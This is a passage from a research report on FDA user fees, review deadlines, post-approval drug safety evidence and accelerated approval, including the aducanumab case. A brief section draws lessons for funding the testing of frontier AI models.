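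Another change would let firms discuss their factories with the FDA three to six months before they apply. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says manufacturing problems are a leading cause of refusals, even for drugs with strong clinical results. Fixing these problems earlier would cut needless delay without reducing scrutiny of the drug.

The staffing plans are less reassuring. Hobbs (2026) reports in *Watchdog Wednesday* that, for the first time in 30 years, the new agreement is shorter and cheaper than the last and includes less hiring. The American Action Forum warns that the agreement's promises depend on experienced staff and that recent turnover puts those promises at risk. If the FDA loses skilled reviewers while its goals stay the same, it will have to complete each review in the same time with less capacity.

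The negotiation also has critics. Michael Carome of the consumer group Public Citizen told POGO, a watchdog organisation, that the fees have tilted the FDA towards protecting industry. David Kessler, who led the agency when the fees began, thinks they have made it stronger on balance, but he warns of "subtle biases". Whether the FDA's dependence on fees amounts to regulatory capture is a separate question from whether faster reviews harmed patients.

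### What happened to review times

Approval times fell sharply after 1992, though they had already been falling. The table gives the time from a firm's first submission to final approval, using FDA data in Philipson, Berndt and colleagues' *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005). This time is longer than the review time in the goals because it includes any time the firm spent answering objections and resubmitting.

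| Period | Mean months to approval | Median months to approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–86 | 33.6 | 27.1 |
| 1987–92 | 28.2 | 23.8 |
| First PDUFA period, 1992–97 | 18.6 | 16.2 |
| Second PDUFA period, 1997–2002 | 16.1 | 12.3 |

The median is now 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

Ernst Berndt and three colleagues estimated how much of the fall in approval times was due to PDUFA. They studied 662 new drugs that firms submitted between 1979 and 2002, and adjusted for each drug's type, priority status and time in clinical trials. Approval times were already falling by about 1.7% a year before PDUFA. The decline sped up to 9–10% a year in the first PDUFA period and slowed to about 5% in the second. Grabowski and Wang report that, on Berndt's estimates, PDUFA accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall between 1992 and 2002.

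Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) instead looked at the number of reviewers. They studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 extra staff. Federal money had been rapidly increasing the number of reviewers for about five years before the Act. They estimated that if the number had stayed at its 1980 level, the average approval would still have taken about 24 months in the late 1990s instead of roughly 14. At their rate, that ten-month difference corresponds to about 300 more staff. They looked for other effects of PDUFA and found none. They also found that large drug firms did not get faster approvals than small ones.

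Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003) took this to mean that the fees did nothing, which goes too far, because the fees paid for some of the staff. A difference in method helps reconcile the two sets of results. Berndt's model has no variable for the number of reviewers, so its estimate of PDUFA's effect includes the effect of the reviewers the fees paid for. Carpenter and his co-authors counted reviewers separately and found that the goals explained little beyond the effect of staffing. Their evidence suggests that Congress could have achieved much of the same speed by paying for reviewers with tax money.

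### Did faster review make drugs less safe?

The simplest test is to count the drugs that the FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew for safety reasons. Berndt and his colleagues found that 2–3% of new drugs were withdrawn both before and after PDUFA, and just as quickly. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). But withdrawals are so rare that the test could easily miss a real increase, as the researchers acknowledge. Counting withdrawals also misses drugs that cause harm but stay on sale because they help more patients than they hurt.

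Philipson and colleagues tried to weigh the harm against the benefit of earlier access. They estimated how much later each of 284 drugs with sales data would have arrived without the Act. They then used the sales to value the earlier arrival, counting both the firms' profits and the value to consumers. The total was $18 billion to $31 billion, which is equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 life-years at $100,000 each.

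To estimate the harm, Philipson and colleagues used nine drugs that firms submitted under PDUFA and later withdrew, including the painkiller Vioxx. They assumed that the FDA would never have approved these drugs without the Act and that the drugs had no benefit. The FDA's database held reports of 3,252 deaths linked to the drugs, or about 56,000 life-years lost. On these figures, the gain from faster review was at least three times the loss. They published a revised version of the analysis in 2008 as *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*.

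The comparison is less favourable than it looks. The gain is a sum of money converted into life-years, not a count of people who lived longer. About $11 billion of that sum is profit for drug firms, and counting only the benefit to consumers reduces the gain to between 70,000 and 190,000 life-years. The result also depends on the dollar value assigned to a life-year, since a higher value converts the same sum into fewer years. At $300,000 per life-year, which the researchers also used, the full gain is 60,000 to 103,000 life-years, and the consumers' part is 23,000 to 63,000.

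Their estimate of the loss could be much too low, although they describe it as an extreme upper bound. It includes only deaths reported to the FDA, mostly by health professionals, who report voluntarily. If a little over three people died for each reported death, the loss would equal the lower estimate of the gain even at $100,000 per life-year. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues studied patients of a large California health provider and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks nationwide, 44% of them fatal. Even the lower figure implies more than 600,000 lost life-years, twice the highest estimate of the gain.

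The FDA might well have approved Vioxx after a longer review, in which case PDUFA is responsible only for the harm done in the months by which it sped up approval. Still, the calculation shows how much an assessment of the whole programme can depend on one widely used drug.

### Counting adverse reactions

Reports of adverse reactions are far more common than withdrawals, so they give researchers more data. In *The risk we bear*, Olson (2008) studied 310 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2001. Doctors and patients reported 96,751 serious reactions to these drugs within two years of approval, including 17,797 deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the federal agency that helped fund the study. A review that was ten months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more deaths. After Olson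 controlled for review speed, the fees themselves had little association with harm.

Grabowski and Wang studied 293 drugs from 1992 to 2002 and found no significant link between review time and serious reactions. They say their results differ from Olson's earlier work partly because they accounted for how long a drug had been sold abroad before it reached the United States and whether it carried a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest, from the start. But Olson's 2008 study also accounts for both, so these factors do not explain why its results differ from theirs.

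The two results are closer than they appear. Grabowski and Wang's main estimate implies that cutting a review from 24 months to 14 is associated with about 4% more serious reactions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5% fewer to 15% more, which includes Olson's 12%. In one version of their model, a ten-month cut is associated with about 10% more reported deaths, close to Olson's 11%, although they suspect that a few unusual drugs produced this result. Among drugs submitted after the Act, the link disappeared, but that estimate was less precise. Their data are compatible both with no harm from speed and with the harm Olson found.

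The FDA reviews some drugs quickly because the patients are very ill, and both studies have to account for this. In Grabowski and Wang's sample, priority drugs averaged 89 reports of serious reactions in their first year of sales, against 29 for standard drugs. Their reviews were also shorter, at 14 months instead of 23. In a simple comparison, the short review would seem to cause harm that comes partly from the disease or from a powerful treatment. For example, the FDA approved the breast cancer drug Herceptin in under five months, while warning doctors that it raised the risk of heart failure. The reviewers had found the hazard and judged that the benefit outweighed it.

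Olson's study and Grabowski and Wang's study both adjust for how novel a drug is and who takes it, but neither can measure exactly how ill the patients were. If the adjustment is too weak, faster reviews look more dangerous than they are. Doctors may also report more reactions to novel drugs out of curiosity.

Both studies are also biased in the other direction, because they hold constant the lag between a drug's first launch abroad and its launch in the United States. Faster approval means that Americans are now often the first to take a new drug, so the FDA can learn less from its use abroad, and neither study counts this as a harm of faster review. Grabowski and Wang estimate that a drug which arrives a year after its first launch elsewhere causes about 20 fewer serious reactions a year than one launched first in the United States, compared with an average of 60 in their sample. But launching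 first also gives American patients the drug's benefits a year earlier, which a count of adverse reactions leaves out.

Together, the studies are consistent with a modest increase in harm from faster review, but they do not establish one. They also do not show that the old delays were worth keeping. Grabowski and Wang point out that a one-year delay can raise the cost of developing a drug by 9–10%, and they would rather use fees to improve monitoring after approval.

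### More reviewers or more pressure

In the review-time model, the remaining risk depends on testing productivity (k) multiplied by review time (t), so halving the review time leaves the same risk only if productivity doubles. The median approval time almost halved between 1987–92 and the second PDUFA period. But some of the time saved was probably time that applications had spent waiting in queues, and firms were running larger clinical trials, which also reveal more hazards. Reviewers may therefore have needed much less than double their earlier productivity to keep the risk the same, though nobody has measured whether they reached that level.

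Grabowski and Wang also distinguish the effect of new staff from the effect of pressure to meet a goal. PDUFA brought both at once, so comparing drugs from before and after 1992 can't separate the two effects. Olson's result is consistent with any extra harm coming from shorter reviews and not from gratitude to the firms that paid. Drugs that the FDA approved just before a goal date offer a better test of the effect of pressure.

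### What this suggests for charges on AI developers

A government could fund the review of frontier models by charging developers, as it does with drug companies. The drug record supports the added funding more clearly than the time goals that came with it. Carpenter and his co-authors found that the amount of funding affected review times much more than its source did, so taxpayers' money should speed up AI testing about as much as fees would. Fees are easier to defend as fair, since the firms that profit from a release would pay for checking it.

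The way a government collects the charge matters more for AI than for drugs. Many drug firms share the cost of PDUFA, but only a few developers build frontier models, so each would supply a large part of the testers' budget. If the charge expired every five years, as PDUFA does, they would have strong influence over the terms of renewal. A permanent charge set by law would weaken that influence, especially if the developers had no formal role in choosing the review times. Firms should also owe the same amount whatever the testers find.

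Drug firms pay for a decision they need before they can sell a drug. AI testers usually can't block a release, so a fee alone would fund more testing without giving them the power to act on the results. More staff would also help less if developers gave them only shallow access to the model.

Part of the money should go to testing and incident reports after release. The FDA's early fees went to review before approval, while monitoring lagged. Olson and the other researchers could still use a national database of adverse reactions. Without something similar for AI, a government that shortened its reviews would be unlikely to find out whether the reviews had become worse.

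## Decision deadlines and the safety of drugs approved just before them

All drugs submitted after 1992 benefited from the extra reviewers, but the FDA approved only some of them in the last weeks before a goal date. If pressure to meet the date harms review, the drugs approved in those weeks should have more safety problems than the rest.

### How the FDA's clock works

After a firm submits its application, the FDA has 60 days to check that it is complete enough to review, and can refuse to file it if it isn't. A team of doctors, pharmacologists, statisticians and chemists then examines the trial results, the drug's toxicity and how the firm makes it. The team may also consult an advisory committee of outside experts. Near the end, the FDA and the firm agree on the label, which sets out the approved uses, doses and warnings.

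Under its first goals, the FDA had until 1997 to reach the point where it reviewed 90% of priority drugs within six months and 90% of standard drugs within 12. The 1997 renewal phased in a ten-month goal for standard drugs, which applied to 30% of applications in fiscal year 1999 and 90% in 2002, according to *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007). Since the 2012 renewal, the clock for entirely new drugs has started after the 60-day filing check, so the goals are eight months from submission for priority drugs and 12 for standard ones. The studies below mostly concern the older, shorter clock.

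If the FDA misses the date, its review continues, whereas under some laws an application is approved automatically when time runs out. No law requires the FDA to meet the date, but Congress has tied the renewal of user fees to the agency's performance, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

The goals measure only whether a decision came in time, so a decision that is one day late counts as a miss, just like one that is a year late. Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues point out that the agency had far less reason to hurry once a standard drug had passed its twelfth month, because the drug could no longer count towards the target. The goals also gave no extra credit for finishing a review in three months instead of 11. As a result, nearly all the pressure fell in the weeks just before the deadline.

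### Approvals pile up before the date

Carpenter tested the effect of this pressure with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in a 2008 article in the New England Journal of Medicine. Using data on new drugs from 1950 to 2005, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in each month of review if it had not already done so. They used a Cox model, which compares these chances between groups and months without assuming that they follow a particular curve over time. After 1992, approvals became concentrated in the two months before the deadline.

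A longer 2012 paper by Carpenter and colleagues extends the data to 2008 and to 1,034 drugs, and adjusts for the size of the FDA's staff and for the 50 largest firms. Once priority drugs had a six-month goal, their approval hazard was eight times as high in month six as in month four. By month eight it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992, approval was less likely in month six than in month four or month eight.

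Standard drugs give even better evidence, because their deadline moved. Under the 12-month goal, approvals peaked in month 12. After 1997 they peaked in month ten, when the approval hazard was about 19 times what it had been in that month under the old goal. The FDA approved no standard drugs in months eight and nine under the new goal. No change in the science of drug review in 1997 favoured month ten, so the deadline must have determined when many of these decisions came. However, the fall after month ten was less sharp and not statistically significant.

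### Later safety problems

The 2008 article then compared the drugs' safety after approval. The FDA approved 313 drugs between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them within the two months before their deadline. KFF Health News reports that 14% of these 97 later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the other 216. A problem counted as severe if the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a new black-box warning.

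Such events are rare, and ordinary regression can mislead in such cases because it relies on an approximation that works well only in large samples. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn therefore used exact logistic regression, which calculates probabilities from all the ways the events could have been distributed among the drugs. The results are odds ratios. A drug's odds of withdrawal are the chance that it is withdrawn divided by the chance that it is not, and an odds ratio of 5 means that the odds are five times as high for deadline drugs as for others.

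The 2012 paper repeated the analysis with 337 drugs from 1993 to 2007. It adjusted for the disease each drug treats (137 diseases in all), priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the firm's experience and the year of submission. The table gives both sets of results with 95% confidence intervals, which for the 2012 paper are calculated from its standard errors.

| Later event | Odds ratio, 2008 article | Odds ratio, 2012 paper |
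|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| A dosage form discontinued | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |

Deadline drugs in the 2012 sample also had about 70% more safety alerts. The result for discontinued dosage forms, such as one strength of a tablet, was much weaker and no longer statistically significant. Firms often drop a dosage form because it sells badly, so this change matters less for judging drug safety.

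The intervals for withdrawals include both a modest increase in the odds and a thirtyfold one, so the central estimate of 6.9 deserves little weight. Both main outcomes are decisions by regulators or firms, which are only a rough guide to how many patients a drug harmed.

### The dispute over the data

FDA staff replied in 2008 that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter agreed that his team had left out "four or five" black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch", according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He released his raw data and a 151-page memo. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that, with the errors corrected and another year of drugs added, 15% of the 88 drugs approved just before deadlines had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

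The gap therefore narrowed from more than fourfold to about threefold. The corrected percentages correspond to roughly 13 deadline drugs and 11 others with severe problems. A simple calculation from these counts gives an odds ratio of 3.4, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 7.9. If three of the 13 drugs had won approval outside the two-month window, the odds ratio would fall to 2.0 and would no longer be statistically significant. With so few cases, the result can depend on disputes over individual warnings and approval dates.

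The 2012 paper met the same kind of objection. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that it contains several clear errors and omits obvious confounders (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result). Using their own version of the data, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli and Lanthier also signed the FDA's reply in 2008, so much of the evidence defending the agency comes from its staff, while much of the evidence against it comes from Carpenter.

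Their result doesn't show that the deadlines were harmless, because a study can easily miss a real doubling of the risk when only a couple of dozen drugs have had severe problems. Despite both disputes, the evidence is still firm that deadlines changed the timing of approvals. The evidence is weaker that drugs approved just before the deadline had more problems later.

### Rushed work or hard cases

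Even if drugs approved just before a deadline do have more safety problems, haste may not be the cause. Suppose the FDA approves simple drugs after eight months and uses the full ten for drugs with puzzling side effects. If 3% of the simple drugs and 15% of the puzzling ones later have safety problems, the drugs approved at the deadline will have five times the rate of problems, even though the reviewers were equally careful with all of them.

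Drugs approved just after the deadline help to show whether later safety problems come from rushed reviews or from the difficulty of the drugs themselves. If difficult drugs take longer to review and difficulty causes the later problems, drugs that missed the deadline should do at least as badly as those that just met it. If haste is the cause, they should do better, because their reviewers were no longer rushing to meet the deadline. Harvard News Office (2008) reports that drugs approved just before the deadline were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn, and two to seven times as likely to receive a new black-box warning, as drugs approved in the months after it.

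This supports haste as the explanation, but the late group is unusual. It includes drugs that the FDA refused at first and approved only after the firm supplied more evidence, while some of the worst drugs refused at first were never approved. Late drugs may therefore be safer because the firm did more work, regardless of how reviewers used the extra weeks. That would still suggest that time is valuable, but not that reviewers were careless when they met the deadline.

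Carpenter and colleagues also compared deadline drugs with drugs that had spent a similar time under review before 1992, when there was no deadline. They report that this supports their main result. But the median approval then took about two years, so a drug approved in 10 or 12 months was probably an easy case, which would make the later deadline drugs look worse.

The 1997 change could provide a cleaner test. A standard drug approved in month 12 met the deadline before the change but missed it afterward. If rushing to meet the deadline causes the extra safety problems, they should have moved with the approvals from months 11 and 12 to months nine and ten. If difficult drugs simply need about a year of review, the problems should have stayed in month 12. The 2012 paper shows that the approvals moved, but its main safety estimates pool the two periods, and separating them would leave very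 few withdrawals to compare.

Another approach is to adjust directly for how difficult each drug was to review. The 2012 paper does this by controlling for priority status and novelty, and by matching each drug approved just before a deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. These methods can only account for recorded differences, so they could miss a reviewer's worry about a few odd liver tests that appear in no researcher's dataset.

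Some FDA officials doubt that more careful review would have helped. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, looked for facts available before approval that could have predicted safety problems afterwards. Priority review and a boxed warning on the original label both predicted them. RAPS reports that drugs with such a warning were nearly four times as likely to receive another one later, and that the officials think greater risk is acceptable in priority drugs because they treat more serious conditions. Few other easily quantified factors made a difference, and the officials concluded that the later problems "are not discernible" during review.

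That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a statistical model's failure to predict a hazard from a handful of recorded facts doesn't prove that an expert with another month would have missed it. Labels in particular can still be improved late in a review. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff said they had to rush to finalise labels at the end of reviews. Carpenter and colleagues found that advisory committees reviewed fewer drugs before approval once the deadlines existed. Under the deadlines, drugs approved in the final two months of the review period seemed less likely than others to go to a committee, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. Members discussed the label at all 26 committee meetings in a sample from 2008, and only two of those discussions were cursory. A drug that skips this step could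 easily reach the market without a warning that the FDA would then have to add.

The studies also leave out the drugs that the FDA refused. Carpenter and colleagues note that refusing a drug before the deadline often just sends the work back to the firm and carries much less risk to the agency's reputation than approving it. A reviewer who runs out of time may therefore refuse a good drug, since a refusal also meets the goal. Patients would then wait needlessly for another round of review, even though the deadline was meant to prevent such delays. A dataset of approved drugs can't show how often this happens.

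### Drugs approved before holidays and month-ends

Calendar dates are useful for testing the effect of haste because they have no obvious connection with how difficult a drug is to review. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied 3,312 approvals in the United States and 4,871 in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. December accounted for 15% of the American approvals and 21% of the others, whereas an even spread would put about 8% in each month. American regulators also approved 45.5% more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in its other ten-day periods.

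Formal targets don't explain these surges. The FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September, and time goals differ by country. Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. Cohen and colleagues infer that regulators like to finish pending work before a break.

They then counted reports of adverse reactions, comparing drugs approved in the same year for the same disease. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than those approved in other months, in both the United States and the European Union. Drugs approved at the end of a month had about 24% more in the United States and 8% more in Europe, though the European figure is less certain. December drugs also had more reports in years when December had a larger share of approvals. In the United States, an increase of nine percentage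 points in that share was associated with 10% more reports for each December drug.

Cohen and colleagues tested in several ways whether the drugs approved in December were harder cases. These drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they act on the body, and they had not been under review for unusually long. The researchers also considered whether firms might time risky applications to fall due in December. They worked out when each American drug was due under the FDA's goals and found that drugs due in December had no more adverse reactions than others. That estimate is imprecise, because its 95% interval runs from about 41% fewer reports to 31% more, which includes the 20% they were trying to explain.

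A result in the appendix also gives reason for caution. The FDA does not take a break for Lunar New Year, so American drugs approved in the week before it should have normal safety records. Their total count of adverse reactions is roughly normal, but they have about 67% more reported deaths than other drugs, a statistically significant difference that haste before a holiday can't explain. The before-holiday estimates rest on only one week of approvals a year, so a few widely used or risky drugs could distort them. The December and month-end results draw on many more drugs and are more credible.

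Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed December reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and the EU. They start with 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 adverse reports per drug, count 20% of the total as excess, and assume that 7.6% of those excess reports are deaths. They treat every reported death as caused by the drug and leave out the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. They acknowledge that more relaxed reviews could do good on balance if regulators are generally too cautious. But a regulator that wanted to relax its standards would have no reason to do so only in December.

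Cohen and colleagues suggest that a hurried regulator would approve a drug instead of refusing it because agencies and journalists count approvals as output, firms and patient groups protest against refusals, and the harm from a bad approval appears years later. This seems to contradict the usual view that officials fear a bad approval more than a delay. Both can be true if fear of blame slows officials while the deadline is distant, and the wish to finish grows as it approaches.

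### Patent examiners who lose time on promotion

The US Patent Office provides a stronger test of time pressure because it assigns most applications at random to examiners within a technical field. A busy examiner therefore gets, on average, the same mix of easy and hard cases as a colleague with more time. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) used records of more than a million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012.

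A patent examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, which includes reading it, searching for earlier inventions and answering the applicant's arguments. The office cuts the allotted time by 10–15% with each promotion to a higher pay grade, assuming that senior examiners work faster. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through their careers, so lasting differences between lenient and strict examiners could not affect the result. Because examiners reach each grade after different numbers of years, they could separate the effect of having less time from that of gaining experience. Some promotions raise pay or status without reducing the allotted time, and these help separate the effect of time from that of promotion itself.

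As their time shrank, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take a lot of work because they often require piecing together several older documents. The allotted time falls by about half between the lowest and highest grades studied. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that this raises the share of applications granted by 10 to 19 percentage points, or 15–28%.

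Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the extra grants were mistakes or whether junior examiners had been rejecting good inventions. They compared outcomes for the same inventions in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Inventions that US examiners approved after their review time was cut were less likely to receive patents there, which suggests that many of the extra grants were mistakes. Giving examiners more time also has drawbacks, as a discussant of the study noted in Written Description's *Frakes & Wasserman on Time-Crunched Patent Examiners* (2014).

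Whether a rushed reviewer wrongly approves or wrongly refuses depends on the law. An American examiner must grant a patent unless they can give a reason to refuse it, so an examiner who runs out of time grants it. A drug company has to prove that its product is safe and effective, so a reviewer who runs out of time can legally refuse it. The size of the effect on patents therefore can't be applied to drugs. But the study does show that skilled reviewers are less thorough when they have less time, even when their cases are no different, which makes it more plausible that haste explains part of Carpenter's result.

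### What makes a deadline harmful

A promotion at the Patent Office reduces the total time for each case, while a deadline also concentrates work in the days before it. A 2011 reform helps separate these effects. Examiners had to meet a quota every two weeks, and they finished a disproportionate share of their work at the end of each period. The office kept the quota but added bonuses based on daily measures of how long applications had been waiting. Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, found that the end-of-period rush almost disappeared and applicants waited much less, with no loss of accuracy. The analysis covered more than seven million applications from 2001 to 2022, according to NBER's *Deadline Effects on Productivity*.

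The reform shows that an agency can push for speed without an abrupt cutoff, at least where much of the delay comes from files waiting. Accuracy did not noticeably improve when the old rush ended, so the reform doesn't show that the rush had made examiners less accurate. In patent work, having too little time per case seems to matter more than doing the work at the last minute.

The review-time model suggests why a cliff edge can still do damage when a case needs more time than the deadline allows. In the starting case, the best review lasts 69 days and has a total public cost of 99c, compared with 140c for stopping after 30 days. If a regulator cares about the public cost but also faces a fixed penalty for passing day 30, it will stop on day 30 whenever that penalty is worth more than 41c to it, leaving a 3.7% chance of clearing a faulty product. If the penalty is instead c for each late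 day, the regulator will continue until day 48 and incur 18c in penalties, and the remaining risk will be 2%. The daily penalty still discourages delay, but it lets the regulator continue as long as another day of review is likely enough to reveal a fault.

A fixed penalty also puts no pressure on regulators to finish cases that are already late. Measuring the average number of days late would keep some pressure on them to finish those cases and reduce the pressure to finish cases that are nearly due.

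The FDA's 90% target makes the deadline slightly less strict, because the agency can miss it for one application in ten. If the agency saves those misses for the drugs that most need more work, the deadline may do little harm. But managers don't know how many hard cases will arrive in a year, so they have a reason to save some of the allowed misses for later. A reviewer with a difficult drug in March may be told to finish on time in case a harder one arrives in August.

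Carpenter and colleagues point out that a missed deadline is obvious and would lead quickly and certainly to a loss of funding, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. A funding condition based only on timeliness would encourage agencies to sacrifice rigour for speed, the same trade that Carpenter's studies seem to detect. Carpenter did not want to abolish deadlines, but he told the Harvard News Office that other mechanisms might balance speed and rigour better.

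Cohen and colleagues propose two remedies for surges in approvals. One would cap the number of drugs a regulator can approve in a month at twice its monthly average over the previous 11 months. This would spread decisions out, but it could also delay a useful drug whose review was finished because too many other reviews had finished at the same time. The other is a "holding tank" in which drugs approved just before the end of a month or year, or before a long holiday, would get one more look afterwards. Patients would wait a few extra weeks for these drugs, though regulators could limit the delay by exempting drugs for people who have no other treatment.

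A deadline does less harm if reviewers can pause it when they find a problem. The European Medicines Agency has 120 days to make its first assessment and send the firm its questions. The clock then stops for up to three months while the firm answers, and the agency has another 90 days to decide on a standard drug. The time a firm spends on a missing analysis therefore doesn't reduce the agency's time to check it. European approvals still surge in December, so the pause evidently doesn't stop reviewers from wanting to finish work before the holidays.

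The FDA can already extend a review goal by three months when a firm submits major new data during the review. The discretionary extension in the proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 would cover cases where the reviewers, not the firm, need more time. Reviewers will use it freely only if an extended review that finishes by its new date counts as on time. But if the FDA extended almost every review, the later date would become the normal deadline, with the same rush before it. Publishing the reason for each extension would let Congress and the firms see which reviews needed the time.

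## Faster drug pathways, with less evidence or better-organised work

A review deadline affects only the last months of a process that takes years, most of them spent on clinical trials. To save more time, a regulator can approve a drug on less evidence and let the firm supply the rest later. Or the regulator and the firm can do the same work faster by running stages in parallel, starting the review before the application is complete, or adding staff.

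The FDA uses both methods, often on the same drug. *Trends, lag and characteristics of rare disease drug approval* lists four expedited programmes: priority review and accelerated approval, which both date from 1992, fast track from 1997 and breakthrough therapy from 2012. Only accelerated approval formally changes what a firm must prove before it can sell a drug. Priority review sets an earlier goal date, while fast track and breakthrough status mainly give firms more contact with reviewers. In practice the line is less sharp, because expedited drugs often reach the market on fewer and shorter trials, as *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes. About two-thirds of the new drugs approved in 2024 used at least one of these programmes, according to Brookings' *FDA's new Commissioner's National Priority Voucher has lofty goals. Can it deliver?*

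### Accelerated approval and its unfinished trials

To win regular approval, a firm normally has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. Accelerated approval lets the firm instead show an effect on a surrogate measure, a scan or laboratory result that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. Tumours can shrink within months, for example, while a difference in survival may take years to appear. In return, the firm must run a confirmatory trial, which often finishes long after the drug goes on sale. If the trial shows a benefit, the FDA grants regular approval. If it fails, or the firm doesn't carry it out, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

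The FDA created the accelerated approval pathway during the AIDS epidemic, and some of its results are impressive. In 2001 the agency approved imatinib for a form of leukaemia on early evidence from blood and bone marrow tests. Later trials showed that most patients survived for many years, and more patients would have died if the agency had waited for that survival data.

Surrogates can also mislead. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* gives the example of Avastin, which the FDA approved for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it had a modest effect on tumour growth. The confirmatory trial did not show that women lived longer, and the drug's side effects could be fatal, so the FDA revoked the approval in 2011. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, was approved in 2011. Its confirmatory trial had failed by 2019, but it kept its approval until 2023.

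Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). Yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, so it must have converted at least nine without such evidence. It often accepted a delay in tumour growth instead. Another ten had been withdrawn, and the remaining seven were still awaiting a decision after a median of 6.3 years.

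The 26 uses without a proven benefit may still help patients. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which can hide a gain in survival. But for years doctors prescribed these drugs, which had known side effects, without knowing whether they helped patients live longer or better.

Many confirmatory trials also run late. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals since 1992 still had unfinished trials, and 35 of these were past their planned completion date, some by more than five years. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion over four years on 18 drugs with overdue trials. A firm whose drug is already on sale has little to gain from a trial that could end those sales. Patients are reluctant to join a trial that might give them a placebo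 when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

Congress addressed these incentives in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022. The FDA can now require a firm to start its confirmatory trial before approval, while patients still have a reason to enrol. The agency must also set conditions for the trial, such as enrolment targets and a completion date, and firms must report progress every six months. The Act made it quicker to withdraw an approval and made it an offence to neglect a required trial. It did not require the trial to measure survival or quality of life, so a firm can still finish on time without showing whether its drug improves either.

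### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, is the best-known case of a drug that entered the market this way against expert advice. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. After analysing more data, Biogen reported that a high dose had slowed patients' decline by 22% in one trial, but the other trial still showed no benefit.

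In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The drug also clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, but an FDA official told the advisers that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for clinical benefit. In June 2021 the agency did use it as a surrogate, granting accelerated approval because the drug reduced amyloid, and three advisers resigned in protest.

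After an investigation, two House committees reported in December 2022 that the FDA had considered the drug for regular approval for nine months and then switched to the accelerated pathway after about three weeks of review. They also criticised the agency's unusually close work with Biogen, which included at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year.

Biogen at first charged $56,000 a year for the drug. In the trials, about four in ten patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, usually without symptoms. In 2022 Medicare decided to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials, and few people took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial before it could show whether the drug worked. The FDA had allowed about nine years for that trial.

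The FDA took about 11 months to review aducanumab, including a three-month extension to study extra data, so reviewers were not short of time. They lacked a third large trial, and more time with the same data could not replace it. A similar drug, lecanemab, later slowed decline by 27% in a large trial, so clearing amyloid may predict some benefit, but the FDA did not have that evidence when it approved aducanumab.

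### Safety problems after expedited approval

Less evidence before approval can also mean that more of a drug's hazards emerge only after approval, when patients are already taking it. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, notes that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If 1,000 people take a drug in a trial, there is a 37% chance that a reaction affecting one person in 1,000 won't appear at all, in which case reviewers can't find it in the results however long they take.

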